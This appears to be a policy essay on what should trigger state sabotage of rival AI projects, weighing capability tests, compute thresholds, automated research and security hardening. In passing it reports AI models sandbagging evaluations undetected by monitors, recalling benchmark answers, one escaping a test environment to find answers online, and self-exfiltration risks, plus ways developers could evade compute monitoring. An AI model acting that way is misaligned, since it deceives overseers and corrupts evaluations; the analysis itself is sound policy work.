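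This also weakens the case for leaving a red line vague. Delaney notes that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and that Russia is deterred anyway. But a pilot knows where the jet is and can turn back, whereas a developer training a model does not know how close the model is to the line.

A model can gain abilities after testing that surprise even its developers, as Abecassis points out in the MIRI essay. One source of these abilities is better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Remler notes that models with better scaffolding score higher on the same cyber problems. Anyone in the world can make these improvements to an open-weight model, so a programmer in a third country could push a Chinese model past an American trigger without any action by the model's developer.

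Tests also lose their value. OpenAI retired two older hacking tests because its models had reached the top of the scale. Astra then scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, and OpenAI suspects this was partly because it had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that. On a version of the test with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, Astra scored 39 percent and the best GPT-5.6 model 11.5 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, but a rival that saw only the perfect score could easily have overestimated Astra. The same thing happens with Chinese models. CAISI wrote its own software test and kept it out of the training data. It found GLM-5.2 much weaker than Opus 4.6 on that test, although the two models have similar hacking ability.

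Abecassis argues that a capability red line would have to be as broad as the progress it is meant to limit, because abilities tend to improve together. A line against models that are good at hacking would in practice restrict models that are good at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Abecassis doubts that a threshold this broad would let states keep the benefits of AI while avoiding escalation, which the MAIM paper suggests they can do.

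### Gaming the tests

The simplest way to avoid a capability trigger is to keep the best model private. Companies already do this for commercial reasons, so it would attract little suspicion. Chinese companies may soon have a legal reason too. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that find software flaws. The rules could keep dangerous tools away from criminals and foreign governments, but they could also keep China's strongest hacking models inside the country, where CAISI could not test them.

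A trigger that relied on released models would encourage this secrecy. Companies would also have good reason to stop admitting what their tests found if doing so might bring on sabotage. OpenAI's August announcement, for example, gave every foreign government an assessment of a model it could not yet use. If such announcements stopped, governments would lose some of their best evidence.

A developer can also release a weakened version of its model. In October 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and practice tasks. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the version for release solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained with that material left in.

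On the same test, Kimi K3 scored 33.3 percent and V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek, scored 85.7 percent (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the new model's gain over K3. Moonshot had kept the general programming material, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. This supports Abecassis's point that hacking skill comes with programming skill, since most of the hacking skill survived a deliberate attempt to remove it.

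The lower score may well reflect sincere restraint. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also published the higher figure, which a company trying to hide its strength would be unlikely to do. But if Moonshot had said nothing, a foreign tester would have measured 81 percent whether the company was being responsible, concealing its capability, or trying to placate Washington, which had accused it in July of using banned American chips.

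If the trigger were set at 85 percent on this test, the released model would score below it and the uncut version above it. An American official might count the uncut version, since Remler argues that no Chinese company can refuse a request from the Communist Party. By withholding the stronger model, Moonshot would then keep it from criminals without making China any safer from attack. If the official counted only the released model, any developer could stay below the trigger by publishing a weaker copy.

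Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, would be the hardest trick to detect. A developer could train a model to make plausible mistakes whenever a problem looked like a test. OpenAI instructed Astra to do something similar and found that it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, even though OpenAI's monitors could read its written reasoning. A foreign government testing a model through a paid account would have less evidence. A government that had the weights could retrain the model and look for a sudden jump in its scores. Retraining removes refusals with little effort, but it may not restore an ability the developer taught the model to hide.

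Developers do respond to published tests. Remler reports that Tencent's Hunyuan models went from refusing 98 percent of harmful biology questions to refusing 6 percent in later releases. ByteDance and MiniMax models showed similar drops, and refusals recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the problem. That response was welcome because the benchmarks measured safeguards. But a developer could also respond to a published hacking test by tuning its model to score low, so a government would want to keep some of its tests secret. It could then not tell the rival exactly where the line was.

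### The case for a capability trigger

A capability trigger is set close to what states fear. The "superweapons" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe include AI systems that locate hidden submarines or mobile missile launchers, and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. Either would frighten a rival because of what it could do, regardless of how the developer built it. A capability trigger would apply equally to a company that trained its model in a huge data center, one that found a cheaper method, and one that copied a competitor.

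A capability trigger also doesn't require a government to judge whether a foreign leader is sincere, or whether the leader's successor will be. The danger may not depend on anyone's intentions. Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 when, as Constantin recounts, it escaped from a closed test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. When Astra reached Critical, OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model itself as well as by people misusing it. A capability trigger covers an accident caused by the model itself in a friendly country's laboratory, which a trigger based on hostile aims would miss.

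With open-weight models, rivals can also check each other's evidence. American and Chinese testers who ran the same model on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts, should get similar scores. If they didn't, they could compare methods to look for the reason. In a crisis, that would give the two governments something more definite to discuss than their opinions of each other's intentions.

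## Triggers set on training runs and automated research

Outsiders can't test a model that a laboratory keeps to itself. An activity trigger avoids this problem because it applies to the work that produces such models. The most important activities are very large training runs and automated AI research. A run that large needs an industrial site that satellites can photograph, although the photographs don't show what the chips are doing. Automated research is closer to what states fear, but from outside it may look like any other use of the same computers.

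### What a data center shows from outside

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centers. It has no spies, so its results are a rough minimum for what a government could find out. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by looking for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. Sharper images, which Epoch AI buys, show how many fans each cooling unit has. Analysts compare the images with building permits and company statements, and sometimes use thermal images from drones to learn when a site has started up.

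The cooling equipment is especially hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that billions of dollars' worth of chips would overheat without it. Large sites also open in stages over months or years, so a foreign government would usually know about one long before anyone trained a model there.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. Many sites smaller than 100 megawatts are missing. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious outdoor fans. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

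Even a perfect survey of the buildings would not show whether the chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or running experiments. Outsiders also may not know which company is using a site, because AI companies often rent computing power from other firms under secret agreements.

### From a site's power to a training run

Outsiders can estimate a data center's cooling capacity and power, as Epoch AI did for Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. At one building there, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. It used a model to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 megawatts of IT power, the power that goes to the computing equipment.

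The next step is to convert power into chips. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's own power use by about 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the other IT equipment. Suppose the site held only Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip that draws about 700 watts:

237,000,000 / (700 × 1.74) ≈ 195,000 chips

Epoch AI thinks the site actually holds four types of Google's own chips, which together match about 199,000 H100s, so the simplification makes little difference here.

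An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40 percent of that speed. Assume also that the whole site works on one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

199,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations

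About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the chips could average anywhere from 30 to 50 percent of their maximum speed, the two uncertainties together give a range of about 0.7 × 10²⁷ to 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations. The site might cross a trigger of 10²⁷ operations after 42 days or after 137.

A mistake about the type of chip could matter more. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have the computing power of 904,000 H100s and use 395 megawatts, about 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt as now. When analysts don't know which chips a site holds, they estimate this from the owner's purchases, assuming chips go into use about three months after sale. Purchases through intermediaries would make the estimate harder.

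An estimate within a factor of two or three is accurate enough to distinguish a frontier site from an ordinary one, but it only covers what the site *could* train. If Google used the Omaha chips only to serve customers, the training compute would be zero, but the satellite images would look the same.

### Staying below a compute threshold

A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold of 10²⁷ operations could split the work. Three sites of 79 megawatts would match Omaha's power, and each would be small enough for Epoch AI to miss. The sites would have to exchange results constantly, which would slow the training somewhat. An agency might find all three and still not realize that they were training the same model. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls this a problem of accounting and attribution, and it becomes harder if the sites belong to different firms or lie in different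 countries. Precise thresholds encourage this. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that an opponent who knows exactly where a red line is can safely go right up to it.

The developer could also claim to be using its chips to serve customers when it is training a model. This would be hard to disprove, especially for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and then adjusts according to the results, because producing the attempts uses chips in much the same way as answering customers does.

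An outsider might not notice even a sharp change in what an AI company is training. In August 2026, after warning that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI restricted where staff could run the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of AI use in its own research, reports that the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent the following week in the reinforcement learning work it analyzed. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. Because OpenAI's total chip use hardly changed, anyone watching its power consumption would probably have seen nothing unusual.

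A third way to stay below the threshold is to need less compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. A trigger based on the size of American training runs would have missed it. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold cites R1 as a warning against measuring progress by counting chips. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

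DeepSeek wasn't trying to avoid a trigger, and R1 followed similar American models. R1 is therefore better evidence that a country can catch up using little compute than that it can take the lead that way. Even so, a fixed threshold becomes less useful as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁶ within three years to cover the same models. By then, many harmless projects might use that much compute.

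Daley adds that a finished model can gain abilities without another training run if it uses more computation on each answer. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished.

### A red line at automated research

Hendrycks's proposed red line, thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, depends less on the size of a training run. A laboratory that found a way to train its models with less computing power would still cross the line if it handed its AI research over to them. Hendrycks expected such a program to take months, during which other states could discover and disrupt it.

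Abecassis objects in the MIRI essay that this is the latest point at which a state could respond. By the time the fleet is at work, the rival already has AI systems that can improve AI and only has to leave them running. Some people also think progress could then be too fast for other states to identify it and react. A laboratory is also unlikely to switch from human to automated research on a particular day. Abecassis expects each new model to speed up researchers a little more than the last, so a foreign government may never see a step large enough to justify sabotage.

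Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months to years between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. If the red line turned out to be too close to superintelligence, states could use the same inspections to support an earlier one. They also defend vague red lines by arguing that no rival seems interested in testing how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke American nuclear retaliation.

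Only some breakout times within "months to years" would leave a state enough time to respond. These projections also describe something nobody has yet observed. The claim about small steps is easier to check, because AI companies have started to measure how much of their research AI does.

### How close is "fully"?

In its September account, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organization were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total working time had been less than the humans'.

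At the same ratio, agents at a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would do 3,100 eight-hour workdays of work each day. Because agents can work around the clock, that would take about 1,030 of them. The laboratory would be approaching the "thousands" in Hendrycks's red line, and would stay on the permitted side mainly because the red line also says "fully".

OpenAI's research was well short of fully automated. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI published a follow-up under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the follow-up found agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Results varied greatly by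 type of work, and agents failed 75 percent of the time at writing complex code for inference, the process of running a finished model.

A success rate for single tasks can give a misleading picture of whole projects. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, each of which must succeed, and agents can't repair a failure. The chance of finishing without human help is:

| Success rate per task | Chance of completing all ten |
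|---|---|
| 46% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Agents can check their work and try again, so their real chances are better than this. But steady improvement on single tasks could still lead to a sudden drop in the number of projects that need people. A government watching for full automation might see little sign of it until shortly before it arrived.

The word "fully" also makes the trigger easy to evade. A laboratory could have one employee approve the agents' plan every morning, which would keep a person involved without slowing the work much. A foreign government would then have to argue that the approval was a formality.

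Research can also speed up greatly while people are still involved. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized a risk report by Anthropic for overlooking this possibility. METR later investigated the company's research from the inside. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) reports that METR found AI capabilities advanced twice as fast in 2026 as in the previous year and a half, and attributed almost all of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

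Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated AI research. It applies when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, interprets the results as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

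A rival could therefore double its rate of progress without crossing Hendrycks's red line. If a response took four months, the rival would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in eight. A government could set the trigger on the rate of progress instead, but METR needed Anthropic's internal evidence to measure that rate. A foreign agency would have to steal that evidence or work with much less.

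### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers about the idea in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

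Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They were divided on whether red lines were a good response, and even supporters saw practical difficulties. Almost all favored greater transparency, and suggestions included mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. One participant warned that governments could set a red line too early and block useful work, or too late for it to have any effect. Another, at a frontier company, thought AI might reach a chosen threshold and turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

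The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before the 2026 measurements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Field and colleagues also defined a red line as a limit that should prompt a major response from developers or governments, so someone might support one as domestic regulation but still oppose foreign sabotage.

The interviews also suggest that outsiders will have less evidence to judge from. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to reserve more of their advanced coding and research systems for internal use. Companies might not want to help their competitors, and they might get more value from scarce chips by using them for their own research. Participants familiar with Chinese AI research said that doubt about AI's ability to rapidly improve itself is widespread in China. If China's leaders share that doubt, they may see an American threat against automated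 research as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry.

### What spies would have to find out

Arnold describes four problems with expecting states to watch each other's AI projects:

- **Proxies.** Chips, computing power and data centers are incomplete signs of progress, because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data matter too.
- **Speed.** A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival understood what had happened.
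- **Decentralization.** At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and a rival would have to watch them all.
- **Espionage.** Spying to check on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its research, and discovery of the spies could itself cause a crisis.

A state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI program. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a push toward superintelligence. In another, American spies miss an important new model design. A state that expected sabotage would also have reason to spread false information that made its program look less advanced.

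The problem with proxies is worst for triggers on training runs, which depend on visible hardware. Espionage matters more for triggers on automated research, since the best evidence would be in a laboratory's internal records. A spy who could tell from those records whether people still directed the work could probably also copy the methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor observability makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Rivals would be suspicious of each other even without red lines, but a state that has publicly threatened to respond to an activity has an extra reason to act on doubtful evidence, because doing nothing could make its threat look empty.

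### Inspections and secrets

Governments could rely less on spies if they let each other inspect data centers. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe explain why governments might refuse. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Nuclear energy is easier to inspect because it occupies a few specialized sites. An inspector at a nuclear power plant also learns little about the country's other military forces, while one checking an AI model might need to see its algorithms, training data and planned uses.

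Governments can sometimes make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while civilian agencies kept large liquid-fueled rockets above ground. The distinct hardware and separate networks that Vaynman and Volpe suggest for military AI would similarly make it easier to distinguish from civilian AI.

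This might help a rival identify AI in weapons, but it is less useful for a trigger set on training, because a frontier run produces a general-purpose model that its owner can later put to military use. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that commercial competition will keep major breakthroughs fairly visible, but most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most advanced systems internal.

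Daley discusses how inspections can expose secrets, drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. A state needs access to a rival's facilities to confirm that the rival is complying, but that access can also expose weaknesses to exploit in a later war. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections could, but they were also opportunities to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

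Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. To check a declaration, inspectors might want to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. From the same information, they could work out how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power, which sites did military work and how its best laboratories organized their research. Better AI tools would help them catch violations, but would also let them extract more secrets from the same records, even years later. Fearing this, the inspected state might hand over less. The other side would then be less certain about compliance and demand more access.

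Monitoring equipment that reported only whether a site had kept to the agreement could reduce the problem. Daley would also let the inspected state check what information had left the site, but considers it unproven that such a system could withstand a determined government.

The agreement would also have to appeal to both sides, which Daley thinks it could if neither expected a small lead in AI to last. A state that expected its lead to bring permanent dominance would have little reason to give its rivals warning. MAIM is meant for a world in which states take that prospect seriously, so the country its proponents would most want to inspect could be the least willing to allow inspections. Inspections also have to produce results quickly, because it is too late for a warning once the developer of a forbidden run has trained and copied the model.

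### Earlier red lines on chips and data centers

Abecassis would avoid many of these difficulties by setting the trigger on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. If the limit were the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at one site, Omaha would be at about twice the limit whatever Google used it for. A foreign agency wouldn't need to see any code or decide whether people were directing the research, and the owner would gain nothing by relabeling a training run as customer service. The agency could also start watching when builders cleared the land.

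A project could still get around this limit by splitting its chips among three sites, so governments would also need to limit the total number of chips or the factories that make them. Daley describes the chip supply chain as concentrated, which should make factories easier to monitor than hundreds of smaller data centers. Even with these limits, better algorithms could let the permitted chips do more every year.

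The proposal would have major drawbacks. Abecassis presents it as a way to forestall advanced AI altogether. Limiting concentrated computing power would restrict medical research and ordinary business services along with dangerous projects. It could also slow safety work. OpenAI argues that automated research might help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and build defenses against dangerous AI.

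The limit in this example would also come too late to prevent the construction of the Omaha site, whose capital cost Epoch AI estimates at $9 billion. Governments would have to close, shrink or exempt such sites. An exemption would favor whichever country had built the most, while closure would require states to give up equipment they already owned and used.

Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier red lines once better transparency makes them enforceable. Abecassis wants to start with hardware because states can already monitor it. Under Abecassis's approach, the threat would cover companies that have never tried to automate AI research, including cloud providers whose customers mostly want ordinary computing.

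## Security hardening as a trigger

Governments can watch how a rival protects its AI projects as well as what the projects do. Security hardening makes a project harder to spy on, steal from or disrupt. It is an activity, but strategists care about it mainly as evidence of intent, because a state that fortifies its data centers may be preparing to ignore threats of sabotage. AI developers also have ordinary reasons to improve their security, and in 2026 outsiders mostly criticized them for doing too little.

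### What hardening consists of

Much security hardening protects a model's weights, because a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. A developer can encrypt the weights, keep them on a few closely watched servers and let staff use the model only through software that makes copying difficult. It can also check employees' backgrounds, look for signs that one of them works for someone else, and move sensitive work to a network with no connection to the internet.

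The American research organization RAND (2024) sorted security measures into five levels by the strongest attacker each would probably stop, with Level 1 stopping only amateurs.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attacks | Storing weights on servers, not laptops; guarding data centers; requiring hardware keys to log in |
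| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | Restricting weights to a few central systems; searching for hidden devices; running a program to catch insiders |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Limiting in hardware how fast data can leave; testing employees' integrity; vetting investors |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keeping weights on a completely isolated network; supervising everyone with access; using only extremely reliable suppliers |

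Limits on outgoing data work because the weights are so large. Suppose they take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 1 megabyte per second. Copying them would take:

2,000,000 megabytes / 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

That gives the developer time to notice, whereas a new training method may be short enough to pass on in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to such research secrets. The top two levels involve sealed-off facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, background checks to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

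RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that some of the necessary technology might take five years to develop. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn level 5 into requirements for AI data centers. The leading companies are far from meeting them. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December *Financial Times* report that security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3. Earlier in the year, *Closing the AI Security Gap* also placed frontier companies at about level 3, although Anthropic had adopted a few measures typical of level 4, such as letting computers run only approved programs. In April, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the first day of its limited release.

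None of these measures would stop a missile. To protect against missiles, a state could spread its chips among many sites, surround them with air defenses or bury them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so a two-year project would take six to ten years. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be harder still. The site would also be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

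### The argument from vulnerability

The case for treating hardening as a trigger has five steps:

1. A threat of sabotage restrains a rival only if the sabotage would work.
2. Hardening makes sabotage less likely to work.
3. A state would pay for hardening only if it planned something that would otherwise bring sabotage on.
4. A state that hardens is therefore preparing to defy the threat.
5. Its rivals will be less able to stop it later, so they should act before the hardening is complete.

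The first step holds for deterrence by denial but not for deterrence by punishment. Burying a data center does not protect its owner's ports or banks, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest threatening assets unrelated to AI. The second step holds for only some measures.

The third step is the weakest, because it leaves out every other reason for hardening. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance that its rival plans a bid for dominance. States with such a plan harden in 90 percent of cases, and states without one do so in 60 percent, because they fear thieves and spies. After the rival hardens, the chance that it has such a plan is:

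(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14 percent

If only 5 percent of states without such a plan hardened, the answer would be 67 percent. Hardening is strong evidence of such a plan only if states without one rarely harden.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a narrower claim. They imagine a rival that is racing toward superintelligence and has already suffered some sabotage as a warning. They write that if it still hardens its project and refuses both transparency and negotiations, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could consider further steps. Refusal does add evidence. If 80 percent of the hardened states with a plan for dominance refused inspections, and 40 percent of those without one did, a refusal would raise the probability of such a plan from 14 percent to 25 percent. States without a plan for dominance could well refuse that often, because inspectors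 may learn military and commercial secrets.

The warning attacks make hardening even weaker evidence of intent. A company that has just been sabotaged will fix the vulnerability the attackers used, whatever its government intends. States would learn more from the hardening a rival did before anyone attacked it.

The fifth step holds even if a state hardens for peaceful reasons, because its rivals still lose some of their ability to stop it if its aims later change. That gives them a reason to object to the hardening without accusing anyone of a plot, but much less reason to attack.

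### Innocent reasons

Foreign espionage is one of the most obvious reasons for an AI company to harden its security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and quotes the head of the intelligence company Strider, who says that states target big technology companies in the same way they target other countries. Beijing might see former CIA officers at an AI company as a sign that Washington was taking control of it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the companies' security as a national responsibility. If it did, a foreign government would find it even harder to tell whether a company was just being cautious or preparing for a national project.

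Developers also harden their security against their own models. A model running inside a company might try to copy itself to outside computers, and limits on outgoing data would help stop both this and theft by humans.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4 across the industry once AI can fully automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, though the company doesn't promise to reach that level unilaterally. The recommendation is meant to prevent catastrophic misuse of stolen or altered models, but it takes effect when rivals would have most reason to fear the project. If companies followed it, tighter security would be a fair sign that a laboratory had a more powerful model, but a poor sign that its government was hostile. For example, a spy who noticed the new restrictions OpenAI placed on Astra in August 2026 could have correctly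 inferred that the model was unusually dangerous, but would have been wrong to infer a plan for world domination.

A trigger on hardening would therefore most affect developers that took precautions. It would also affect countries unequally. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of the frontier Chinese models known to outsiders have open weights, so their developers have no need to guard those weights. American companies keep their best models closed and would have to worry about the trigger much sooner. If a Chinese company that gave its models away suddenly isolated its networks, it could not be doing so to protect its released weights, although it might have an unreleased model to protect.

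Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states keep dangerous weights away from rogue actors, with security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who would leak a model for ideological reasons. RAND's level 3 covers much the same attackers. They advise against trying to keep out superpowers, which could take years of extreme effort. They add that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would send that talent abroad. Moving everyone else to an isolated site would also increase the risk of escalation.

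On this advice, level 3 is prudent and level 5 is provocative. That boundary may move, because it depends on what rogue actors can do. If AI gives criminals hacking skills that only governments used to have, a company will need defenses that can stop governments just to keep criminals out.

### Can outsiders tell protection against theft from protection against sabotage?

A rival that wants to keep its ability to sabotage a project could tolerate protection against theft and object only to protection against sabotage. RAND's levels don't make this distinction, because the 2024 study covers theft of weights but not the tampering and interruptions to service that a saboteur wants to cause. A company could reach level 5 while its data center remained vulnerable to a missile strike.

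| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting weights and limiting outgoing data | Much harder | Little change | No |
| Vetting and monitoring staff | Much harder | Harder for insiders | Partly |
| Isolating networks | Much harder | Harder for remote hackers | Rarely |
| Keeping very few copies of the weights | Harder | Easier | No |
| Dispersing sites and backup copies | Easier | Harder | Sites often, backups no |
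| Burying sites or adding air defenses | Little change | Harder for missiles and aircraft | Yes |

Limits on outgoing data are the clearest example of a measure that protects only against theft, because a thief has to get terabytes out of the network, while a saboteur may only need to get a small program in. Vetting and isolated networks help against both theft and sabotage. For example, a background check might catch an employee with access to the weights who plans to copy or corrupt them for a foreign government.

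The number of copies of the weights is a better sign of whether a state is guarding against theft or sabotage. RAND advises companies to keep weights on a limited number of systems, because every extra copy is another target for thieves. A state expecting sabotage would instead store spare copies in several places. But a backup in a vault is cheap and almost impossible to detect, so a state could preserve much of its project through an attack on the weights without building anything a satellite could photograph.

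Sites are easier to see, but there are several possible reasons for choosing them. A company may spread its data centers around a country because no single place has enough electricity, or to keep its service running during a storm. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers in remote areas so that an attack on one would not endanger a city, but a suspicious rival could mistake a remote location for an attempt to hide. Burial and air defenses are harder to explain as ordinary business, and they would make the most usable trigger of the measures in the table. However, a government might put air defenses around a data center because it feared terrorists with drones.

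Protecting an AI project against theft can also make a physical attack on it more likely. MAIM's escalation ladder starts with spying and covert sabotage, which depend on hackers and insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues write that an unknown flaw in the office messaging program Slack, or in an iPhone, is enough to spy on most AI companies. A company that closed such holes to keep out thieves would also deprive a rival government of its best source of information about the project. If the company then isolated its networks, the rival's gentler forms of sabotage might stop working too, which would leave physical attacks as a larger share of its remaining options.

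### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed this kind of problem in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states respond with their own steps, and all the states can end up in more danger even though none wanted to attack. Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defense and whether states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one.

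| | Others can't recognize defense | Others can recognize defense |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous case, since states arm against each other and gain by striking first | No dilemma, but aggression may still pay |
| **Defense has the advantage** | A milder dilemma, since states can protect themselves without threatening others much | The safest case |

When others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, peaceful states can show that they are peaceful by choosing defensive weapons. A fortress is a classic example, because it can't advance into a neighbor's territory.

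Security hardening is hard to interpret as a trigger. Fortifying an AI project threatens nobody in itself, but it may give the owner time to finish a system that does. Nuclear strategists faced a similar problem with missile defenses, which might have let one side strike first and then block the weakened reply. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union responded with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited such defenses. They propose formal understandings that states will not fortify huge data centers, and add that rumors of fortification could cause alarm even if building it would be impractical.

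A state that wanted to look peaceful in Jervis's sense could guard its weights closely while leaving its data centers above ground, undefended and few in number. This would show that it feared theft more than being stopped. But it would then rely on its rivals to attack only truly dangerous projects, and some governments would refuse to take that risk.

### The case for hardening

Some strategists at RAND recommend hardening because it makes an attack less tempting. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls this approach Resilient Equilibrium. Mazarr had already criticized MAIM, with two RAND colleagues, as a hair-trigger balance. The alternative has four parts:

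- The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects.
- The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI programs.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.
- It would make its society and AI industry resilient, partly by hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening AI infrastructure.

Mazarr attributes the nuclear peace of the Cold War to each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. Because a first strike could not disarm the enemy, neither side gained by launching one. MAIM reverses this by keeping AI projects easy to attack. Under Resilient Equilibrium, a state considering a strike would expect it to fail and to provoke retaliation.

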